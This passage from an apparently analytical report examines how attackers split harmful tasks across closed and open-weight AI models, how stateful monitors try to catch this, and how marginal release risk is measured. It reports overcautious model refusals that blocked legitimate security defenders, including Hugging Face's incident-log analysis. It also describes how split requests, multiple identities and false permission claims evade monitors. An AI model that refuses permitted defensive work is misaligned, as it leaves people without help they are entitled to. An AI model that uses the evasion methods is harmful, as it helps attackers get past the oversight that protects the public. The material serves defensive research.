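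When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the stateful monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. At a hundred to one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% with 1.47% false alarms, while the ordinary monitor caught 55%. Linking therefore raised the catch rate by roughly ten percentage points, but a real service would have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

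*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. It trains one embedding model to group fragments of the same malicious aim, and uses an ordinary embedding model as a check against linking strangers who merely share an interest. The dataset contains 3.62 million requests and about 8,700 malicious aims. In tests, the system detected more than 76% of the malicious aims it had not seen in training, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. However, the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, and few of them would closely resemble part of an attack.

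Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a provider cannot link an attacker's identities, it cannot, in general, reliably stop these attacks while keeping false blocks low. They tested ten policies, including a version of TwinGate, on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help, and none did both.

### Tracking what the user has received

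A monitor could try to infer what a user intends, but users can lie about their purpose. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, instead record what the model has actually supplied. Experts first divide each known type of attack into components. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each component as supplied (1) or not (0). Magnet combines the sessions into one inventory per user:

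V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here each v is the list of marks for one session, and a component counts as supplied if any session supplied it. In an invented example, an attack has five components, and a user receives components 1 and 3 on Monday, 3 again on Wednesday and 5 on Friday. The inventory is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which is three of the five components. If the threshold is 60%, Magnet flags the user. Repeated answers and unrelated conversations don't change the total.

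Isak and Dressman tried two harmful projects, phishing and an improvised weapon, on nine closed models to produce attacks they could use to test monitors. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each part had its own session. The success rate did not increase meaningfully for two of the models. They then compared three monitors on 336 scenarios, which included harmless WildChat conversations and failed attacks.

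| Monitor | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

The last figure follows from Magnet's recall and its F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Most of the improvement came from simply looking across sessions. With so few scenarios, Magnet's three-point lead over the other stateful monitor could be due to chance. Isak and Dressman do not give a false-alarm rate, but if half of the scenarios were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones.

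Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already divided into components, and it was tested under the assumption that an attacker has one user ID and uses one family of models. An attacker who combines models is harder to detect. If an uncensored model had supplied two of the three components in the example, the closed provider's inventory would show one of five, well below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch that would also flag many people who needed the same component for an ordinary reason.

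### Deciding when to intervene

An alarm is of little use after stolen data has left a network, but a very early alarm may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong. To measure timing as well as detection, Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. They define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the split-up tasks, the window is typically ten messages long.

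Most of the 17 monitor configurations tested caught 78–96% of the split-up tasks when allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. But the first alarm fell inside the harm window in only 14–50% of cases. Monitors that judged the agent's actions, at 33–50%, mostly did better on timing than those that judged the content of the conversation.

Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, which is less of a failure than the scores suggest because an early alarm still stops a real attacker. The researchers examined 21 early alarms and found that all but one came after something harmful. But the earlier the alarm, the less evidence a human reviewer has for deciding whether to close an account.

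Monitors also flagged transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would have started doing harm. With most of the language models that Pramod and colleagues tried, the action-based monitors flagged 28–48% of such transcripts. The researchers count these alarms as false, though a provider might want to know who made the requests.

One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real transcripts may be harder to judge. The benchmark also has a single agent carry out the whole task. If an attacker instead uses a closed model only for the harmless part, that model may never commit to anything harmful, and the provider's records would then contain no harm window.

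### What a small false-alarm rate means for a large service

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million users in a month and 1,000 of them are attackers who split up their work. The service's monitor catches 80% of the attackers. The table shows how the results depend on the share of innocent users the monitor wrongly flags.

| False-alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Alarms that are correct |
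|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,999 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 800 | about 1,000 | 44% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags 125 innocent people for every attacker. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the provider would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers. The provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.008% for half of the alarms to be correct.

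The published rates are not directly comparable with this table because they are usually per conversation or request instead of per user. At Brown and colleagues' rate of 1.47% per conversation, a person with 20 harmless conversations a month would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who works on a sensitive subject would set off the monitor repeatedly, while most people never would.

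The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. A second automated check barely affects an innocent user, but losing their account could stop their work.

### Refusals that hinder defenders

Security professionals are among the most likely to resemble attackers, because they study the same software and use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

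The study used models from 2024, and its refusal count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, so the figures are not a good estimate of how often current models refuse. Models refused more often when users claimed to be authorised, refusing 21.8% of those requests compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claims from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the wording itself seems to matter, even if people may also mention permission more often in sensitive requests. The attackers CrowdStrike investigated in 2026 often succeeded with false claims of permission, which suggests that models can't reliably tell honest claims from false ones.

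After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to use commercial AI models, Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

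Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable local model ready before they need one. The lack of refusals that makes GLM-5.2 useful to defenders also makes it useful to attackers. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

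Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that a skilled company can benefit from an open-weight model, but it is weak evidence about organisations that lack a security team or the hardware to run such a model.

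### Identity checks and vetted access

A provider can reduce the harm to defenders by giving verified users more freedom, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April 2026, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Approved users get models that refuse less security work, and those who pass further checks can apply for a special version, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that it will initially go to a small number of approved customers.

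Vetted access protects sensitive abilities, but an attacker who combines models may need only ordinary ones. For example, an attacker could ask one model for a working program without special approval, then have another model add a flaw. Restricting whole subjects would not solve this either, since Kaunismaa and colleagues' attack worked even against a system that refused nearly all of their original harmless chemistry questions.

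Identity checks for every user would make accounts easier to link and banned accounts harder to replace. They would also exclude people without suitable documents and discourage those with good reasons to stay anonymous. A criminal who steals a verified customer's key would still get that customer's access.

Monitoring also conflicts with promises of privacy. Some business customers pay for services that do not keep their data, so a stateful monitor has no history to analyze. OpenAI says it may limit access to its more permissive models for these customers and for those who use the models through another company's platform. A hospital or law firm might therefore have to choose between confidentiality and the most useful model.

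### Sharing information between companies

Some attackers use several hosted models, as the groups that combined Claude with DeepSeek appear to have done. Each company then has only part of the evidence. Isak and Dressman argue for monitoring that does not depend on a single provider, and suggest linking accounts through payment details, device information and internet addresses. They leave testing these signals to future work, so it is unclear how many more attacks such monitoring would catch.

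Companies could share details of accounts they have confirmed as abusive, or search one another's conversation records. Searching records would reveal more about split-up tasks but would intrude much more on privacy. Liao and colleagues warn that even one provider's searchable archive raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data and who may read it. If companies shared every alarm without checking it first, an innocent person flagged by one could also lose access to all of them.

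Sharing would help most when each part of an attack passes through some company's servers, and much less when the attacker uses an uncensored model on their own computer for the malicious part.

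## How the lead of closed models affects the gain from combining

Using a closed model exposes an attacker to the provider's monitoring, so it makes sense only if that model can do something the attacker's open-weight model can't. When the closed model does the hard, harmless part of a task and the open-weight model the easy, malicious part,

gain = (closed model's success on the harmless part − open-weight model's success on the harmless part) × open-weight model's success on the malicious part

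In the earlier invented example, the gain was (90% − 10%) × 70%, or 56 percentage points. If a new open-weight model could do the hard part 85% of the time, the gain would shrink to 3.5 points, and few attackers would risk an account ban for that. If closed models then pulled ahead on some harder task, their harmless help would be worth more again.

The last term has the opposite effect, because a better open-weight model can do more with the help it gets. If its success on the malicious part rose from 70% to 95% and the closed model kept its 80-point lead, the gain would grow from 56 to 76 points. Experiments have found both effects. Gemma-4-31B made much better use of a closed model's help with hacking than the smaller Gemma-4-12B did, while on Brown and colleagues' biology questions the large Qwen models gained less than the small one.

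### AISI's estimate of the lag

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. For each open-weight model, it looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. It tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 were for experts with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens. AISI also used cyber ranges, mainly The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million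 tokens.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Seven months fits GLM-5.2 but is too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro on the simulated network, where V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking.

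Both models lagged further behind on the long attack than on the narrow tasks, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such a model lacks the skill for the next step or struggles to sustain a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker because a closed model might supply missing technical knowledge in answer to an innocent-looking question, but could hardly direct a whole break-in without the purpose becoming apparent.

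AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The token limit seems to have mattered little, since the closest closed models were the same when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks. The ranges had no active defenders, and the results don't cover biology or other fields. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Because of those jumps, newer closed models were already well ahead of the one that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months.

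### Kimi K3 and its successor

A few weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the strongest open-weight model at hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together in July. The table's results come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the 76% and GLM-5.2's zero, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

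| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. It grades 16 stages of progress, according to TechInformed, so a model can score 32% without completing an attack. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards and found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere. The table therefore compares the models' skill, and an ordinary user of the closed models would get much less help from them.

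These results also show how much the lag depends on whether one counts first completions or success rates. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, which suggests a lag of about three months. But Kimi K3 failed in nine out of ten runs, while the best closed models failed in only three or four.

The evaluator Irregular tested Kimi K3 by running its own copy of the model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios, which closed models had begun to solve only in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of a harder set that involves open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with working reliably for a long time and recovering from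 setbacks. If so, using a closed model only to answer factual questions would not remove the gap. Handing it whole subtasks might, as it did when gpt-oss supervised several GPT-5.2 agents.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without any cuts to hacking material solved 90.5%. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot made the cuts to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with open weights, but kept the model's general coding skills. The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, and an attacker could regain about half of that by using DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%.

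Closed models will do ordinary programming for anyone, but someone with Kimi K3.1 Pro has very little to gain from using them for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot says the model is still behind the best closed models at hacking, but closed models are most likely to refuse that work, so someone combining the models can't easily exploit that lead.

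The Decoder suggests a reason for a similar pattern in Kimi K3. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, as the US government alleges, it could have picked up general skills but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for it. The allegation is disputed. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly after Moonshot removed hacking material from its training, so a shortage of such material can't fully explain Kimi K3's low scores.

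AISI's July estimate doesn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 23 October. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes no test of the model and no update to the estimate.

### A jump at the closed frontier

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The range has much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building it and expected it to last much longer than it did.

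| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had only a goal and a starting point, and they did original security research to reach the goal, including building their own tools.

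*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists reasons for caution. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It had automated protection but no security team to respond, one important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A configuration mistake also let the models skip a stage that AISI meant them to complete. These conditions make the range easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, but GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time.

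Tests of shorter tasks would not have predicted such a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. A long attack fails if any step fails, so a modest improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into success. For example, if an attack had 50 independent steps, a model that got each one right 94% of the time would complete the attack about 5% of the time.

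AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only the three OpenAI models, so it can't be used to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. General rankings are no substitute, because they mostly measure skills other than hacking. This applies to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

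Attackers can't simply use the skill that AISI measured, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that with safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who combines models would seek help with the requests that the closed model still answers. Some of the work on Zero Energy drew on cryptography and operating system internals, which programmers ask about every day. It is unknown how far answers on these subjects would help an open-weight model get through such a network.

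### Why a lag in months doesn't measure the gain

AISI estimated the lag to show defenders how long they have before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. The estimate is sensible for that purpose, but it applies to attackers who wait for an open-weight model to catch up on its own. Attackers who combine open-weight and closed models might get some of that ability sooner.

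A lead measured in months doesn't show how much closed models improved in that time. In each of the following hypothetical cases, the open-weight model is six months behind and succeeds at the easy, malicious part 70% of the time.

| What happened in the six months | Open-weight model on the hard part | Closed model on the hard part, if willing | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, hard part harmless | 50% | 60% | 7 points |
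| A jump, hard part harmless | 50% | 95% | 31.5 points |
| A jump, hard part openly malicious | 50% | 95%, but it nearly always refuses | 0 points |

How far Kimi K3.1 Pro lags behind closed models depends on how the lag is measured. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that it took only 93 days to match a closed model on one general index. On another, it scores 55, which is 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the gap in points is closer to what an attacker would want to know.

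In the last case in the table, the closed model has a large lead, but this doesn't help the attacker because the model refuses the work where it leads. AISI sorts its narrow tasks by difficulty, not by whether a closed model with its safeguards on would help with them, so we can't use the lag to tell this case from the one above it.

Price also complicates the comparison. AISI compared the costs of narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, and of a full 100-million-token run on a range.

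| | Per narrow task | Per range run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | about $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

An attacker could pay for about 71 range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would make up for a lack of skill if the failures were random. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten, so seven independent runs would give it a slightly better than even chance of completing it at least once. Retrying helps much less if a model stalls at the same step each time.

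These are the developers' advertised prices, and someone who runs an uncensored copy privately pays for hardware instead. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. An attacker with one graphics card is therefore much further behind the closed models than AISI's four to seven months, and might use a closed model for harmless work just because it's cheaper than buying better equipment.

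Closed models' lead can also depend on the scaffold. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). An attacker who can get the same improvement from free software has less need for a closed model.

### Measuring the gain directly

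A direct test would run a leading open-weight model, with its refusals removed, on the same long tasks twice, first alone and then with the option to consult a closed model whose safeguards are on. Both runs would use the same scaffold and total budget, and the difference in success between them would be the gain from combining. Repeating the test with older and newer closed models would show how the gain changes as the closed models' lead grows.

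Nobody appears to have published such a test. Russinovich and colleagues came close, but their open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, has only about a ninetieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Brown and colleagues paired much larger open-weight models with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but only on multiple-choice questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared successive closed models, but their open-weight model could not ask for help during the task. AISI already has the ranges and has run both open-weight and closed models on one of them, The Last Ones, but it has not combined them.

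## Choosing the baseline for the marginal risk of a release

The marginal risk of a release is the best result attackers can reach with it minus the best result they can reach without it. As a formula:

marginal risk of m = V(B + m) − V(B)

Here m is the new model, and B is the counterfactual baseline, which contains everything attackers would have if m were not released. V of a set is the highest success rate attackers can achieve using the models, tools and information in it, alone or in any combination.

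By this definition, marginal risk can't be negative, because attackers can always ignore a new model. Many evaluations test the new model alone and subtract a rival model's score, which often gives a negative number. A negative result only means the new model is weaker than the rival, and attackers may still gain from using both.

V has to describe a particular kind of attacker. A very large open-weight model adds little for a hobbyist who can't run it, while a small, efficient one may help the hobbyist and add nothing for a well-funded group. As a success rate, V leaves out how many people attack and how much damage each success does. If a release makes an existing attack ten times cheaper, V may stay the same while the number of attacks rises.

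The added risk may also be temporary. If a rival was going to publish an equally useful model in four months, the release adds risk for only those four months. However, a developer can rarely be sure of a rival's plans.

### Six steps for assessing an open release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, one kind of misuse at a time:

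1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could adapt its defences to the added risk.
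6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open-weight models had increased the risk to society, but they don't say that the six were wrong.

They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers already had older tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of people who have not consented. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, and others can then use it with far less skill than Photoshop requires. Many of these generators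 run on a phone or laptop, and people had already used them to cause harm.

The first result is partly out of date. BOSSAI's operator has since used uncensored models to look for weaknesses in hundreds of organisations, with limited success. Kapoor and colleagues included the sixth step partly because they expected such changes. Their low estimate assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools.

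The framework mostly treats closed models as an alternative to open-weight ones. It calls for estimating how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed models and older technology, and suggests comparing an open release with offering the same model through a provider's service. An attacker who combines models uses both kinds, so closed models belong in both the baseline risk and the risk after release. The fourth step can account for this if the assessor considers what attackers could do with the existing closed models and the new open-weight model together.

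Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. It also can't make companies coordinate, which is a problem when one company's model does the hard part of an attack and another's does the malicious part.

### How the baseline changes the estimate

Suppose a developer removes the refusals from its new open-weight model and finds that the model completes a harmful task 15% of the time. The table compares this result with six baselines, using invented numbers throughout.

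| Baseline | Success without the new model | New model alone minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | 13 points |
| Existing open-weight models as released | 5% | 10 points |
| The same models after equal fine-tuning and with equal tools | 12% | 3 points |
| Closed models with safeguards | 4% | 11 points |
| Closed models without refusals | 30% | −15 points |
| Best existing combination | 20% | −5 points |

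If attackers could reach 28% by adding the new model to what they already have, the marginal risk would be 8 points (28 − 20). None of the six comparisons in the table gives that number, because all of them test the new model alone.

An **internet-only baseline** gives the highest estimate of marginal risk. Anthropic's biology trials used one, and Amazon's 2025 safety framework measures uplift beyond publicly available research and tools such as internet search. This baseline shows the total change due to AI, but the estimate includes abilities that attackers could already get from older models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline without modern AI "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous existing models "post-AI". It reviews developers' safety policies and concludes that they are inconsistent about which one they use.

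**Existing open-weight models as released.** Developers of open-weight models often favour this baseline. Thinking Machines Lab mainly asked whether its model Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). If the developer has fine-tuned only its own model for misuse, the comparison overstates the added risk. If it has modified neither model, refusals can hide what either one could do, so the comparison could err in either direction.

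Giving rival models the same fine-tuning and tools as the new model lowers the estimate of marginal risk, because the baseline then includes what attackers could make of those rivals. This is the fairest way to compare open-weight models, but the developer has to repeat the expensive part of the study for every rival. Tse and colleagues recommend both worst-case testing and comparison with existing models, and criticize most evaluations for still not making such comparisons systematically.

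Using closed models with safeguards as the baseline raises the estimated marginal risk of releasing an uncensored model, since the closed models refuse much of the work. Kapoor and colleagues suggest this baseline as one option but warn against assuming that a provider's safeguards work. Someone who had found a reliable jailbreak would have a much higher baseline than 4%.

OpenAI used **closed models without refusals** as the baseline for gpt-oss in biology. In the example, this baseline makes the new model look harmless, but ordinary attackers don't have such models.

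The **best existing combination** is the baseline in the definition, and it follows from Jones and colleagues' argument. It is the hardest baseline to measure because testers can try only some of the possible combinations, so the best result they find is a lower bound on what existing combinations can do. If they search harder for combinations that include the new model than for those that don't, they will overstate the marginal risk.

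*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks also compared their models with those of competitors, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

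Meta's 2025 framework was unusually demanding in that a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If attackers have two equally useful open-weight models, each can stay below the threshold because the other exists.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse and gave it a browser, but did neither for the other models. They acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst-case capabilities.

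Even with these advantages, the modified gpt-oss scored only about the same as Kimi K2 on a test of tacit knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 on finding errors in protocols. On the long-answer test, all three comparison models scored within its margin of error. It scored clearly higher than them only on the questions about experts' unpublished protocols. The original gpt-oss also led on those questions, so the extra training doesn't explain that lead.

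Wallace and colleagues argue that the unequal treatment makes their conclusion safer. Most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still beat it must be more capable. The argument is good where a rival wins, but where gpt-oss wins, the results can't show whether its release added a new ability or the researchers had just put more work into gpt-oss.

To estimate what a rival open-weight model could do with browsing, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that apparently runs on DeepSeek R1. The biosecurity group SecureBio ran four more tests. The modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, and about the same as o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

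For cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which refused 0.7% of the time. This comparison included no other open-weight models, so it can't show whether gpt-oss improved on the hacking abilities that anyone could already download. OpenAI's case on cybersecurity depended more on gpt-oss scoring below o3, which OpenAI considered well below its "High" level of hacking ability.

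In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which was itself below that level. Wallace and colleagues considered the marginal risk small because existing open-weight models were nearly as capable as gpt-oss and because its abilities were limited in absolute terms. They add that their results are noisy and that scores leave out other differences between models, such as how easy they are to run or fine-tune. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but the company also considered possible attacks and available safeguards.

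### Is a closed model without refusals really an upper bound?

Wallace and colleagues describe the helpful-only o3 as an upper bound on what attackers could get from a closed model, and they cite Jones and colleagues on this point, so they had considered combinations of models.

An upper bound on what attackers already have can't show that a release adds little. Suppose that attackers' best existing method works 10% of the time, a new open-weight model succeeds 40% of the time, and a helpful-only closed model, used as the upper bound, would succeed 50% of the time. The new model is below the upper bound but adds at least 30 percentage points. To show that the marginal risk is small, the developer needs evidence of what attackers can do now.

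The upper bound is better evidence about absolute risk. If o3 without refusals falls short of the "High" level, and gpt-oss and o3 together can't outperform o3 without refusals, then attackers who combine the two models will also fall short.

Whether the pair can outperform o3 depends on how good each model is at each part of a task. If attackers give each part to the better model, and the closed model is at least as good at every part, the open-weight model helps only by complying with requests that the closed model refuses. A closed model without refusals would comply with those requests too.

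The bound fails if a specialised open-weight model is better at one part. Suppose the closed model succeeds at the hard part 90% of the time but at the malicious part only 60% of the time, even when willing. The specialised model succeeds 10% and 99% of the time. The results for the whole task are:

- closed model without refusals: 90% × 60% = 54%
- specialised model alone: 10% × 99% = 9.9%
- each model on its better part: 90% × 99% = about 89%

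Even if it is real, gpt-oss's one-point lead over o3 on one biology test is too small to raise the bound much. A narrow biological model could be a greater problem, since specialised design software considerably improved closed models' results in *DRYLAB-Bench*.

Even equal average skill isn't enough to make the bound hold. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of problems, and the attacker can recognise a correct solution. Trying both models solves 75% of the problems if their failures are independent, and all of them if one always succeeds where the other fails. The upper bound therefore has to allow for open-weight models that make different mistakes, as well as those with better average scores.

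The choice of o3 is also open to question. When OpenAI did the study, it already treated a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology. An attacker could have sent the harmless parts of a project to that model, so helpful-only o3 is not an upper limit on what gpt-oss could do with help from a stronger model.

### The model released second appears to add most of the risk

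In the earlier example, the closed model completes the whole task about 0.9% of the time by itself, the open-weight model 7% and the pair 63%. If we also assume that attackers get nowhere without either model, the marginal risks are:

| Order of release | Added by the first model | Added by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, then closed model | 7 points | 56 points |
| Closed model, then open-weight model | about 1 point | about 62 points |

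The models are the same in both rows, but the closed model's marginal risk is 1 point or 56, depending only on whether the open-weight model is already available. If the closed model refused every malicious request, it would add nothing when released first but still add 56 points when released second, without producing anything harmful. This is why Jones and colleagues write that the marginal risk of even an "aligned" model, one that behaves as its developer intends, could be large.

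When attackers combine models, a larger baseline can raise the estimated marginal risk of a new model, because a tool already in the baseline may be what makes the new model useful. If evaluators compare only single models, adding another model to the baseline can lower the estimate but not raise it.

Models with the same strengths have the opposite effect. Suppose a second company releases an open-weight model that succeeds and fails on the same tasks as the first company's. Although the two models are equally dangerous, the first release would have added 62 points and the second zero, because attackers already had the first model.

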